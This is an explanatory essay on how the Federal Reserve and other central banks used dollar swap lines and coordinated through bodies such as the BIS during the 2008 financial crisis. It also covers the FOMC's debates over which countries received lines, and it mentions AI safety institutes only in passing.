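# How central banks and financial regulators coordinated in the 2008 crisis, and whether AI safety institutes could do the same

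## The network that existed before the crisis

At nine in the morning on 29 September 2008, the Federal Open Market Committee (2008), which sets US interest rates, held a conference call and voted to raise the limit on borrowing by nine foreign central banks from $290 billion to $620 billion. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced the decision at ten.

No treaty or parliamentary vote authorized these loans. They rested on working relations that central banks had built over several decades, and on relations among finance ministries and bank supervisors, which proved much slower. Governments have more recently set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, and have linked them in an international network. Whether that network could act as quickly in an emergency depends a good deal on what made part of the financial network quick. Most of the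 financial network was in place by the summer of 2007.

### Why a bank outside the US needs dollars

A central bank issues a country's money and steers short-term interest rates. Commercial banks hold accounts with it and settle what they owe each other by moving balances between those accounts. When a bank has good assets but cannot find cash, the central bank can lend against those assets, a role economists call lender of last resort. The US central bank is the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the euro area's is the European Central Bank (ECB), and the UK's is the Bank of England. A central bank never runs out of its own currency, because it creates the money it lends by crediting the borrower's account, but it cannot create another central bank's currency.

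That limit matters because many banks outside the US hold dollar assets. *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines since 1962* (Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, 2014) describes how, from around 2000, foreign banks increasingly bought these assets with short-term borrowing. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt buys $1 billion of US mortgage securities that run for ten years. Its deposits are in euros, so it borrows the dollars for three months from other banks and investors, or it borrows euros and exchanges them for dollars under a contract to exchange them back later. Either way, it has to renew the borrowing every three months for ten years. This short-term borrowing is its dollar funding. If lenders withdraw it, the bank must sell the securities into a falling market, buy dollars at whatever price it can get, or default.

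The ECB can give a Frankfurt bank only limited help. It owns some dollar reserves, but central banks keep their reserves largely in US government bonds and similar assets, which they have to sell to raise cash. The buyer pays with dollars that were already circulating, so when the ECB lends them to the Frankfurt bank, the market as a whole has no more dollars than before. Bordo and colleagues conclude that only the Fed could add to the total. A bank in London can write a dollar deposit into its own books, but that is a promise to pay dollars, and somebody eventually has to settle it through an account at the Fed. Most foreign banks could not borrow from the Fed directly, though some had US branches that could.

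A swap line gets round this. The Fed credits dollars to the foreign central bank's account in New York and receives the same value in, say, euros. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks. On an agreed date, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign central bank pays interest.

### The standing ties in 2007

The oldest meeting place for central bankers was the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own and use as their own bank. In 2007, according to the BIS's *Organisation, governance and activities*, 55 central banks had votes at its general meeting. Their governors met every two months, normally in Basel. More than thirty governors discussed the world economy at one meeting, another was open to all the shareholders, and the governors of the Group of Ten (eleven rich industrial countries,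 despite the name) met separately. Over the previous year, the full group had discussed topics such as the measurement of inflation, payment systems and the quality of statistics, which seem to have had little to do with preparing for an emergency.

The benefit may instead have come from discreet exchanges and personal relationships. The economic historian Schenk (2020), in *Central bank cooperation and US dollar liquidity*, describes the BIS as a place for both, and sees busy governors' continued attendance as some evidence that it was useful. She acknowledges that the discretion served partly to avoid publicity and parliamentary scrutiny.

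Committees of specialists worked below the governors, and these seem closer to what the crisis would require. The Markets Committee, which also met every two months, brought together the officials who ran market operations at the Group of Ten central banks and would have to carry out any swap their governors agreed on. Donald Kohn, vice chairman of the Fed's board, chaired the Committee on the Global Financial System, which in the year before the crisis had discussed what a sudden repricing of risk might do. Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, chaired the committee on payment systems. Both men voted during the call of 29 September 2008.

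The bank supervisors' own body, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, had a less promising start. After a string of bank failures in the summer of 1974, the Group of Ten governors wanted an early-warning system for cross-border banking crises. George Blunden of the Bank of England, who chaired the new committee, rejected the idea at its first meeting. Schenk recounts that the members instead shared good practice and confidential knowledge, which they called gossip. They could not agree on which central bank should act as lender of last resort to a bank that operated in several countries, often in dollars. She distinguishes cooperation, meaning the exchange of information and methods, from coordination, which involves common rules or joint action and requires each party to give up some control. The committee cooperated in its first years but resisted coordination.

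By 2007 the committee mainly wrote standards. Officials from over 120 countries had attended the October 2006 conference that endorsed its revised core principles of supervision. More than 90 countries planned to adopt Basel II, its second set of rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, though the BIS reported that some expected to start slightly later than they had said in 2004. These standards are soft law, which means they aren't binding in a country until it writes them into its own law.

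Finance ministers were part of the network through the G7 (the US, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and the UK). G7 ministers and central bank governors had worked together on the Asian crisis of 1997 and the Russian crisis of 1998, and they tended to meet around events already scheduled. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank-IMF annual meetings 2007* (2007) lists one such meeting on 19 October, alongside the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

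The G7 had also created the newest of these bodies. In October 1998 it asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, how the various supervisors and international institutions might work together better. In *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, Tietmeyer (1999) concluded that each of them watched a part of the financial system and none had enough information to judge the whole. He saw no need for sweeping institutional change and proposed a Financial Stability Forum, where each G7 country would send three people (from the finance ministry, the central bank and the senior supervisor) to sit with delegates from the IMF, the World Bank, the BIS, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the main regulatory committees. His plan came to 35 seats besides the chair's, with a small secretariat in Basel. European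 Voice (1999) reported that the G7 ministers and governors endorsed the plan that February and wanted the forum to meet twice a year. The Financial Stability Forum (1999) announced its first meeting for 14 April, a little over six months after the G7's request to Tietmeyer.

Six months is quick for a new international body. But the forum could only discuss, report and ask its members to act. Neither it nor the Basel Committee had money to lend or authority over any bank. The forum's members replaced it with the Financial Stability Board in April 2009. The central banks, by contrast, could each act on their own account the morning after a conversation in Basel, and they had already acted this way many times with swap lines.

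### Swap lines from 1962 to 2001

The Fed opened its network of swap lines in March 1962 to discourage foreign central banks from exchanging their dollars for US gold. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, they could do so at $35 an ounce, and by then foreigners held more dollars than the US had gold to cover. The Fed used the swap lines to offer central banks that took in more dollars than they wanted protection against a fall in the dollar.

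The Swiss National Bank was by far the largest user of the network. When speculators sold dollars for Swiss francs, the bank was left with dollars it did not want. The Fed swapped new dollars for francs, agreeing to reverse the exchange later at the same rate, and used the francs to buy the unwanted dollars. The bank ended up with as many dollars as before, but it could now return them at a guaranteed rate, so it had less reason to ask for gold. The Fed intended the swaps to cover temporary flows. Each drawing ran for three months, could be renewed once, and had to end within a year.

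European central bankers were reluctant to join when Charles Coombs, who ran foreign exchange operations at the New York Fed, toured their capitals in the spring of 1962. Schenk found in the archives that they could not see the point of standing facilities and feared the Fed would use the money to work against their own market operations. The Bank of England's deputy governor wrote that he would have recommended rejecting the proposal on its merits as an exchange operation, but he acknowledged its symbolic importance. By the end of 1962, the Fed nevertheless had swap lines with the central banks of nine countries, worth up to $900 million in all. By August 1971, the network had grown to $11.7 billion and included 14 central banks and the BIS.

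One use of the old network does resemble what central banks did in 2008. By the mid-1960s banks outside the US were lending and borrowing large sums in dollars in the Eurodollar market, where interest rates tended to jump at the end of the year. In December 1966 the BIS drew $200 million on its line with the Fed, added other funds and placed the dollars with commercial banks. With contributions from other central banks, the operation totaled about $800 million. The Fed and the BIS ran such operations five times between 1966 and 1968, and rates eased afterwards. The operations stopped partly because the Fed had begun to tighten credit at home and no longer wanted lower dollar rates abroad.

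The Fed had also had bad experiences with the network. When President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold in August 1971, the Fed still owed $3 billion in foreign currencies that then rose in price. The Fed and the US Treasury took seven and a half years to pay off their debts and together lost about $2.5 billion. During Mexico's crisis of 1994–95, Congress refused the administration's request for loan guarantees, and some members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) worried that lending to Mexico through a swap line meant bypassing Congress, which might respond by curbing the Fed's independence. In November 1998 the committee closed all its standing swap lines except those with Canada and Mexico.

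Fed staff had already pointed out the gap this would leave. In a 1996 memorandum that Bordo and colleagues quote, three of them, including Kohn, recommended keeping a way to supply dollars to foreign central banks whose commercial banks suddenly lost their dollar funding.

The need arose within three years of the closure. The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged the systems New York's banks used to make payments and settle government bond trades. Some US branches of foreign banks needed dollars but had not placed enough collateral with the Fed to borrow from it. The FOMC met on each of the next three days, according to the New Bagehot Project's case study *United States*. On 12 September it agreed a $50 billion line with the ECB, on the 13th it raised Canada's existing line from $2 billion to $10 billion, and on the 14th it agreed a $30 billion line with the Bank of England. Each arrangement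 expired after 30 days. Only the ECB drew on its line. It took its first $5.4 billion on the 12th, a day before the public announcement, owed $19.5 billion at the peak and had repaid everything by the 17th.

The Fed's chairman and the president of the New York Fed were both abroad on September 11, 2001, so the speed of the response did not depend on their presence. The Fed already had the legal authority to act and a proven form of contract to use. The FOMC routinely renewed its instructions on foreign currency operations, most recently that January, and these specified which decisions officials had to bring back to the committee. Meanwhile, the BIS was trying to raise dollar loans from US commercial banks for European central banks. Fed officials considered routing dollars through the BIS but decided this was too complicated.

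The 2001 shock was easier to handle than the 2008 crisis, though, which makes it a limited precedent. It had an obvious date and cause, the trouble came more from damaged equipment than from bad loans, and the ECB needed the money for less than a week. Once the temporary swap lines lapsed, the Fed was back to lines of $2 billion for Canada and $3 billion for Mexico. Central banks entered 2007 with a method, the authority to use it and a group of officials who knew one another, but they had to arrange the money again.

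### Networks and treaties

Political scientists call ties of this kind transgovernmental relations. Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, defined them as direct dealings between parts of different governments that cabinets or chief executives do not control or closely guide. They thought frequent personal contact among officials made such dealings easier. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, emphasized habit, defining a government network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders.

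The two definitions differ slightly. Independent central banks meet both. The G7 finance ministers meet Slaughter's, but it is hard to argue that they act without guidance from cabinets, since they sit in cabinets themselves. A workable common definition of a transgovernmental network is a set of regular working ties between officials of the same kind in different countries, who deal with each other directly rather than through foreign ministries. Slaughter divides regulators' networks into those that exchange information, those that help enforce each other's laws, and those that harmonize rules. The Markets Committee is the first type, and the Basel Committee is close to the third. A swap line does not fit well into any of the three, because the central banks involved back a promise with their own balance sheets.

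A treaty takes longer. Governments negotiate a text, which can take years when many states are involved. Their representatives sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. In the US, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The treaty binds no state until it enters into force, usually when a set number of states have ratified it. For the ECB's line in 2001, by contrast, two institutions agreed on terms, the FOMC approved them, and dollars moved the same day.

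The comparison somewhat favors networks because it sets their fastest product against states' slowest instrument. Basel II also came out of a network, and countries were still implementing it in 2007. Scholars disagree about how much networks can achieve, and the record of 2008 offers evidence for both sides.

### When the clock starts

Whether officials acted fast can depend on the starting point. The increase of 29 September 2008 took one hour counting from the conference call, but that leaves out the earlier dealings with nine central banks. It took 14 days counting from the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank, and 417 days counting from when the money markets first seized up.

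All the lead times given below for the financial crisis start from those last two events. A lead time is the interval from a stated event to a decision or to the moment it takes effect. On 9 August 2007, banks suddenly became unwilling to lend to one another. On 15 September 2008, Lehman failed, and a shortage of dollars that central banks had been treating for months became far worse. Both dates are needed because counting only from Lehman ignores a year of warning and makes the authorities look quick, while counting only from August 2007 makes them look slow to respond to a collapse that was still thirteen months away.

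## The dollar swap lines, December 2007 to October 2008

The BIS estimated that Dutch, German, Swiss and UK banks together had a dollar funding gap of about $1 trillion by mid-2007, according to *Federal Reserve Financial Crisis Response* (2016). Money markets seized up that August, and in December the Fed announced the first swap lines of the crisis, which totaled $24 billion. By October 2008, it was offering its main partners as many dollars as they asked for.

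### How a swap works

Suppose banks in the euro area need $10 billion for four weeks, and a euro costs $1.40. The ECB asks the Fed for the money under its swap line. The Fed credits $10 billion to the ECB's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the ECB credits about €7.14 billion ($10 billion divided by 1.40) to an account that the Fed holds with it. At the outset, the two central banks also commit to reversing the exchange in 28 days at $1.40, whatever the market rate is by then.

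The ECB then auctions the dollars to commercial banks against collateral. For its first two auctions, in December 2007, it took the same collateral it accepted in its own lending operations (ECB 2007). That suited banks whose good assets were in Europe and therefore of little use for borrowing in New York. The dollars move from the ECB's account at the New York Fed to the account of the bank that clears the borrower's dollar payments.

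After 28 days the commercial banks repay the ECB, the ECB returns the $10 billion, and the Fed gives back the €7.14 billion. The ECB also pays interest, which at 3% a year comes to about $23.3 million ($10 billion × 0.03 × 28/360, because money markets use a 360-day year). Under the plan Fed staff drew up in September 2007, the ECB would charge its banks the rate it paid the Fed, so it would make no profit on the loans.

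The Fed has no contract with the commercial banks. The Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* explains that the foreign central bank bears the credit risk. If a bank that borrowed $500 million fails, the ECB still owes the Fed the full $10 billion and has to recover what it can from the collateral. The Fed also loses nothing if the euro falls. At $1.25 per euro, the €7.14 billion would fetch only about $8.93 billion in the market, but the ECB has to buy it back for $10 billion.

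The Fed would lose money only if the ECB failed to pay. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks held about $200 billion in reserves, and Fed staff judged the credit risk to be virtually nil.

### Four months of talks

The Fed wanted to lend dollars to the ECB before the ECB was willing to borrow them as a standalone measure. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, proposed the idea to the FOMC on 18 September 2007, 40 days after the markets seized up. He described a surprisingly large number of problems in Europe's dollar markets, some of which had spread to the US (Federal Reserve, 2007). He later explained that European banks looked for dollars early in the day, which often pushed up the overnight interest rate that the Fed was trying to hold steady.

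Bernanke was also looking for an alternative to the discount window, where US banks can borrow from the Fed against collateral. Banks avoided it because others might take a loan as a sign of distress. Fed staff proposed auctioning 28-day loans. Kohn, the board's vice chairman, thought these would carry less stigma, because a bank that bids on Monday for money it will receive on Thursday does not look desperate.

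The two ideas merged in conversations with Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president. The Fed would auction dollars in the US, while the ECB and the Swiss National Bank would hold parallel auctions at home with dollars from swap lines. The staff planned for up to $80 billion in the US, $40 billion through the ECB and $20 billion through the Swiss National Bank.

The swap lines would also change who judged the borrowers. Many European banks had US branches that could bid in the Fed's own auctions, so without a swap line they would borrow from the Fed. Karen Johnson, the Fed official who presented the swap proposal, said that barring them from the auctions would overturn the US policy of treating foreign-owned banks like domestic ones. Geithner, of the New York Fed, argued that a bank's home authorities were better placed to tell whether it was short of cash or insolvent, and he wanted those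 authorities to have the dollars to act on that judgment.

The committee disagreed about what was wrong with the markets. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, thought banks were paying more for longer-term loans because lending to them had become riskier. If so, cheap loans from the Fed would subsidize the weakest banks and lead everyone to expect the same help next time, a problem economists call moral hazard. Bernanke replied that a market can run so short of cash that prices fall below what the assets are worth, and that central banks exist partly to lend against good collateral then.

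Lacker objected mainly to the US auctions. He was more comfortable with the swap lines, because the foreign central banks would bear the credit risk. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed did not oppose them either, but he feared that the public would see the whole package as a bailout of Europeans. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed worried about how markets would interpret the UK's absence. He also suggested holding a trial auction, perhaps once a year, so that banks would know the procedure before they needed it.

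Bernanke didn't ask for a vote. Markets seemed to be improving, and the committee had just cut its main interest rate by half a percentage point. He promised to call the members together again before using either tool.

By 6 December conditions were worse than in September. William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told the committee that LIBOR-OIS spreads had passed their September peaks. A two-day loan over the end of the year cost about 11%. Some dealers had stopped quoting prices in the market where European banks exchanged borrowed euros for dollars.

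The Fed now planned to hold its auctions alone and told the other central banks so. The ECB, which met that same day, asked for a swap line anyway. The Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007* (2007) records Bernanke's explanation of the delay. He said Fed officials had wanted a swap line for some time, but the ECB had refused one except as part of a broader operation. Even now it wanted the line only if the US auctions went ahead, not if the Fed merely made its discount window cheaper.

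Bernanke did not say why. A likely reason is that European officials still saw the crisis as mainly American. A swap line alone would have looked like US help for European banks, while dollar auctions on both sides of the Atlantic looked like a joint response to a shared problem.

Poole asked why the ECB needed a $20 billion line when it already had large dollar reserves. Nathan Sheets, a Fed economist, answered that working together would give the Fed advance notice of the ECB's plans and make the overnight rate easier to control. Poole also thought the whole effort was too small, because banks' funding problem was in the hundreds of billions of dollars and the Fed was offering tens of billions.

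Poole cast the only vote against the ECB's line, which passed nine to one. It allowed the ECB to borrow up to $20 billion, in draws of up to $10 billion, for up to 180 days. Five days later the committee approved $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. Poole dissented again, arguing that the Swiss had ample dollar reserves, according to Federal Reserve minutes.

On 12 December 2007, 125 days after the markets seized up, the Fed announced both lines, for $20 billion and $4 billion (Federal Reserve, 2007). The September plan, which the committee never adopted, had proposed $40 billion and $20 billion. The Bank of England and the Bank of Canada announced measures the same morning. Bernanke had told the committee that the Bank of England might offer sterling, which was unrelated to the swap lines, and that announcing everything together would show markets that the central banks were in touch.

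Kevin Warsh, a member of the Fed's board, told his colleagues that nobody could call this a rapid response, since versions of the idea had been circulating for months. The committee had seen a detailed plan 40 days into the 125-day period. The Fed spent the remaining 85 days waiting to see whether markets would recover and finding a form that the ECB would accept.

### From $67 billion to $290 billion

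The lines grew slowly until Lehman failed. According to a chronology by the ECB (2014), the ECB's limit was $30 billion from 11 March 2008 and $55 billion from 2 May, though the second figure may combine two increases. By early September the Swiss limit was $12 billion, so the lines totaled $67 billion.

The FOMC already had a regular meeting scheduled for 16 September, the morning after Lehman's bankruptcy. Bernanke asked it for temporary authority to use swap lines as needed, according to the transcript excerpt in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. The committee agreed unanimously. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008), it authorized its Foreign Currency Subcommittee, a small group of senior members, to expand existing lines and open new ones until 30 January 2009. The minutes mention no limit on the amounts and no list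 of eligible central banks.

This delegation removed a slow step. In December 2007, every member had a chance to speak about a $20 billion line, and most did. After 16 September 2008, a few people could approve a request as soon as a foreign central bank made it.

| Date | Limits set, in billions of dollars | Total | Days since 9 August 2007 | Days since Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | ECB 20, Switzerland 4 | 24 | 125 | – |
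| Before Lehman's failure | ECB 55, Switzerland 12 | 67 | – | – |
| 18 September 2008 | ECB 110, Switzerland 27; new lines for Japan 60, UK 40, Canada 10 | 247 | 406 | 3 |
| 24 September 2008 | New lines for Australia 10, Sweden 10, Denmark 5, Norway 5 | 277 | 412 | 9 |
| 26 September 2008 | ECB 120, Switzerland 30 | 290 | 414 | 11 |
| 29 September 2008 | ECB 240, Japan 120, UK 80, Switzerland 60; Canada, Australia and Sweden 30 each; Denmark and Norway 15 each | 620 | 417 | 14 |
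| 13 October 2008 | No limit for the ECB, the UK and Switzerland | No fixed total | 431 | 28 |

The first expansion came two days after the vote. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced it at 3 a.m. in Washington, 9 a.m. in Frankfurt, so that European banks would have the news as their working day began. The expansion added $180 billion and extended the lines to the central banks of Japan, the UK and Canada. It also let the central banks lend dollars overnight, not just for longer terms.

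Four smaller lines followed on 24 September. Two days later, the Federal Reserve enlarged its lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank by a combined $13 billion. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced that these two central banks and the Bank of England would offer one-week loans to carry banks past the end of the quarter, when banks tidy their published balance sheets and tend to lend less.

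Officials could now act within days, but they kept underestimating the problem. The swap line limits had more than quadrupled since Lehman failed, and by the following weekend the Fed was urging its partners to ask for more.

### The call of 29 September

Three European governments had spent that weekend rescuing Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, and the UK had nationalized the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley. In the US, officials had arranged the sale of Wachovia, a large bank that was running out of cash. The FOMC's call began at nine on Monday morning, with the swap lines as the first of three topics.

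Dudley reported that all nine foreign central banks had decided to seek larger lines, "with some encouragement on our part". The Fed would double the limits of the larger borrowers and triple those of the smaller ones. The Bank of Japan had not yet confirmed, though Dudley expected to hear from it soon. The committee still included $120 billion for Japan in the resolution it adopted a few minutes later.

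Dudley did not expect the central banks to use the full amounts. He described the increase as insurance in case markets got worse, and as a way to reassure them in the meantime. The three-month LIBOR-OIS spread had been over 200 basis points on Friday, and he suspected that LIBOR understated what banks were paying to borrow. Almost all lending between banks was now overnight.

Bernanke told the members that the subcommittee already had the power to approve the increase, and that he had put it to a vote because of its size. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked what could go wrong for the Fed's balance sheet. Bernanke answered that the lines carried no credit risk because the other parties were central banks. Evans said he did not recognize some of the foreign banks borrowing in the Fed's auctions, but he supposed the foreign central banks were careful about whom they lent to.

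There was little further debate. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed asked which programs the committee was extending to 30 April 2009, and was told it was extending only the swap lines, so that a three-month loan could run past the end of the year.

All ten members voted yes, and Bernanke excused Dudley to prepare the ten o'clock announcement. Bernanke noted for the record that the three officials briefing the committee had worked all night. One of them, the Fed's general counsel Scott Alvarez, had been working on Wachovia.

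The Federal Open Market Committee transcript therefore records the last and easiest part of the decision. Before the call began, Fed officials had chosen the amounts, obtained agreement from eight of the nine central banks and scheduled the announcement. The members could decide quickly because they had argued a year earlier about the contract, the credit risk and the purpose of the lines.

Dudley did worry about the Fed's need to take about as many dollars out of the banking system as it put in. When the Fed lends newly created dollars, banks have more cash and lend it to one another at lower rates, which can push the overnight rate below the FOMC's target. In December 2007 the staff had expected to remove the extra dollars largely by letting some of the Fed's Treasury bills mature.

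With hundreds of billions going out, that was no longer enough. The US Treasury was helping by selling extra bills and depositing the proceeds at the Fed, and these deposits would reach $400 billion by the end of the week. But the Treasury could borrow only up to a legal limit, and Dudley warned that its remaining room, about $900 billion a week earlier, was shrinking fast.

The Fed addressed this problem by paying interest on the cash that banks kept with it. A bank that can earn interest at the Fed has little reason to lend for much less, so the extra dollars do less to pull the overnight rate down. Congress granted the Fed this power on 3 October in the financial rescue law. Without it, the Fed would probably have found it harder to consider unlimited swap lines.

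### Lending without a limit

Banks were still scrambling for dollars after the limits were raised. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm whose commentary is hostile to the Fed, reports that on 8 October the ECB drew $130 billion for two one-day operations at an interest rate of 11.96%.

Part of the trouble was that the auctions offered a fixed amount of dollars. If a central bank offers $40 billion and its banks want $60 billion, the banks bid against each other, some get nothing, and everyone can see from the high rate how worried they are. The central bank can instead set the interest rate itself and lend each bank as much as it asks for, provided the bank has the collateral. Bankers call this full allotment. It reduces banks' need to hoard dollars because they know they can borrow more the following week.

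A central bank can't offer full allotment with a capped swap line, because it can't promise dollars it might be unable to get. On 13 October, 28 days after Lehman's failure, the Fed removed the caps for the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank, and the next day it did the same for the Bank of Japan. The other five lines kept their limits. When the Fed revived the program in May 2010, its statement, republished by ForexLive, again provided for full allotment by the three European central banks and a $30 billion cap for Canada.

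The amount outstanding peaked at a little over $580 billion in December 2008, below the combined limit of $620 billion set on 29 September. Removing the caps could still have made a difference, because one central bank can reach its limit while another has room under its own. The promise could also have affected banks that never borrowed, since it was partly meant to stop them from hoarding.

Allen and Moessner (2010) describe emergency lending through these lines as the crisis's main innovation in central bank cooperation. This type of contract was over forty years old, but the scale was new, and so was the lender's willingness to let the borrower decide the final amount.

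### Whether the lines made dollars cheaper

*The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge 2010) concludes that the program improved foreign central banks' ability to provide dollars, which is close to true by definition. It is harder to establish that the lines lowered the price of dollars for banks in general, including those that borrowed from other sources.

Economists usually measure that price by calculating what a bank pays to borrow in its own currency and exchange the money for dollars. Suppose a bank can borrow euros for three months at 5% a year, while banks with direct access to dollars pay 4%. It sells the euros at $1.40 and agrees in advance on a price for buying them back. In a calm market the repurchase price would be about $1.3965, and the bank would in effect pay 4% a year for its dollars. If nervous counterparties demand $1.4035, it pays about 6%.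 The extra two percentage points are a deviation from covered interest parity, the rule that dollars should cost the same whether a bank borrows them directly or borrows another currency and exchanges it.

Baba and Packer's 2009 paper *From Turmoil to Crisis* tracked this gap for the euro, the Swiss franc and sterling before and after Lehman's failure, allowing for changes in how risky markets considered the banks. It found that, after Lehman failed, the gap was smaller when the three European central banks auctioned dollars and when the Fed committed itself to unlimited lines. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu, who studied overseas dollar funding costs for the New York Fed, also concluded that the lines had eased the pressure, drawing on prices and the views of market participants. The New York Fed operated the lines, so it was assessing its own program.

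The Fed almost never announced a swap line by itself, which complicates both studies. It announced the first two together with its new domestic auctions. Foreign banks with US branches could bid in those auctions, so some of the dollars that reached European banks came from the auctions rather than the swap lines. On 29 September the Fed raised the swap limits to $620 billion and, in the same announcement, tripled the planned size of the auctions from $150 billion to $450 billion. That afternoon the House of Representatives voted down the Treasury's rescue plan, and markets fell sharply.

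In *Central Bank Swap Lines* (2022), Bahaj and Reis got around part of this problem by studying a later, cleaner event. On 30 November 2011, the Fed and its partners cut the price of borrowing through the lines from 100 to 50 basis points above the expected overnight rate. In theory, that price should limit how much banks will pay in the market, because a bank with collateral can go to its central bank instead. Bahaj and Reis compared currencies whose central banks had swap lines with those whose central banks did not, so anything that affected all currencies alike, such as general relief in the markets, would cancel out. After the cut, large deviations became less common in the first group relative to the second.

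This is the strongest evidence that the lines work as intended, but it comes from a change in the price of existing lines during a milder crisis. It cannot show how much the lines achieved in the autumn of 2008, when many banks were short of acceptable collateral and some were close to insolvency.

The three-month LIBOR-OIS spread stood above 200 basis points on 26 September 2008, after three expansions of the swap lines in nine days, and it passed 360 on 10 October, when the limits on the lines were more than twice as high. This could mean that the lines had failed, or that the spread would have risen further without them. The spread started to fall in the week of 13 October, when the limits were removed. But European governments had just promised to guarantee bank debts and put capital into their banks, and the US Treasury announced similar measures on 14 October. The effects of policies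 introduced within two or three days of each other are hard to separate using daily prices, so estimates of what unlimited lending achieved in 2008 probably include some of the effect of the bank rescues.

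## Who received a swap line, in 2008 and since

By mid-October 2008, nine foreign central banks, all serving rich economies, had swap lines under the Fed's crisis program. The dollar shortage had also reached Brazil, South Korea and other emerging economies without such lines. On 28 October, 43 days after Lehman's failure and 446 days after money markets first seized up, the FOMC added five countries. It approved a $15 billion line for New Zealand without discussion. Discussion of the lines for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore fills nearly thirty pages of the transcript in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008).

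### The debate of 28 October

Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Mexico's central bank, had asked for a swap line during that month's annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) explains that several large Mexican companies had taken currency positions that lost money as the dollar rose, which threatened to undermine confidence in the whole economy. Ortiz meant to meet the immediate need from Mexico's own reserves and wanted the swap line mostly for reassurance.

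Nathan Sheets, the first of those three writers, was the Fed economist who presented the proposal to the committee, so the 2018 account is partly a defense of his own work. In 2008 he gave three reasons for choosing these countries: they were large or financially important (Brazil, Mexico and South Korea each had an economy of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a financial center), they had run sound policies and were suffering mainly from trouble that had started elsewhere, and a swap line had a good chance of helping them.

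The terms were stricter than those for rich countries. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, each line had a limit of $30 billion and would expire on 30 April 2009. Every drawing needed approval, which the committee's Foreign Currency Subcommittee could give for up to $5 billion. A central bank that drew dollars would have to announce it and explain how it had distributed them. If it failed to repay, the New York Fed could seize other assets that the central bank held there. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed pointed out that a country about to default could withdraw those assets first. Sheets conceded this, but said the country would have to move quickly, since no drawing would last more than three months.

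Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked what reserves are for if countries don't use them in a crisis. All four countries had plenty, and none had immediate plans to draw on a swap line. Geithner answered that a central bank may need a large sum at an unpredictable moment, and that selling US government bonds during a panic is a poor way to raise it. Kohn worried that forced sales of the reserves held in US mortgage agency bonds would push up the cost of American mortgages.

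Lacker, of the Richmond Fed, suggested lending against the Treasury bonds instead of the foreign currency, which would have been safer for the Fed. Rosengren pointed out that if any country with enough Treasuries at the New York Fed could borrow against them, the committee would not have to decide which countries deserved help. Kohn worried that demanding such collateral would make the four countries look like doubtful borrowers, and Fisher, of the Dallas Fed, thought they would take it as an insult. Bernanke objected that it would mean renegotiating everything, when he wanted to announce the lines the next day.

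He wanted that date because the IMF was about to approve a new quick-lending facility, and Bernanke had agreed with the IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, that the two institutions would announce their measures together. Plosser, of the Philadelphia Fed, asked why the four countries couldn't go to the IMF first. Sheets replied that the IMF could lend about $250 billion in total, and the four lines came to $120 billion. If the Fed took on the largest potential borrowers, the IMF would have more left for everyone else. The four countries were also very reluctant to become IMF clients again.

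Sheets said that even a week earlier he would not have believed the IMF could put a facility together so fast. He and his colleagues later suggested that the Fed's plans had sped up the IMF's work. No country ever borrowed from the facility, which they attribute to the stigma of borrowing from the IMF and to the facility's conditions, even though these were light.

The members worried most that more countries would ask for swap lines. Officials at the Treasury and the State Department had endorsed the four countries but warned of a "pile on" if the Fed went further. Plosser expected other central banks to band together and demand the same treatment. Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed thought that helping these four could make investors more nervous about similar countries that were left out. Sheets admitted that any boundary would be somewhat arbitrary.

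All ten voters supported the lines, though Plosser and Stern did so reluctantly. The committee was divided over who should handle future applicants. Randall Kroszner was willing to leave them to the subcommittee, as were Geithner and Kevin Warsh, who thought such decisions might have to be quick. Four others wanted the full committee to decide, and Bernanke accepted that. The committee thus took back some of the control it had given up for the sake of speed six weeks earlier, when the borrowers were more familiar.

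The four countries made little use of their lines. South Korea's drawings peaked at just over $16 billion in early 2009. Mexico drew $3.2 billion once, as a precaution, and Brazil and Singapore drew nothing. This fits the idea that the lines were meant to reassure investors, but it doesn't show that they did.

### The countries that were turned away

Fisher asked whether anyone else had approached the Fed. Sheets said yes, named them, and added that the staff had done everything possible to discourage such requests. The Fed blacked out the names before releasing the transcript.

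Iceland's is the only refused request that the transcript describes. Iceland had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion, a lot for its economy but very little next to the roughly $170 billion its banks owed. Depositors and lenders had lost confidence in those banks, and the staff concluded that a line of that size would not restore it.

The rest of the list is less certain. Citing the economist Eswar Prasad, Sheets and colleagues list unsuccessful requests from Chile, Indonesia, Peru and the Dominican Republic. *This Time It's Personal* (Sahasrabuddhe 2022) also cites Prasad, but lists refusals to Chile, Hungary, Iceland, India, Russia and Turkey. Only Chile appears on both lists. At the meeting, members discussed Chile, India and South Africa as possible future applicants, which isn't evidence that any of these countries had already asked.

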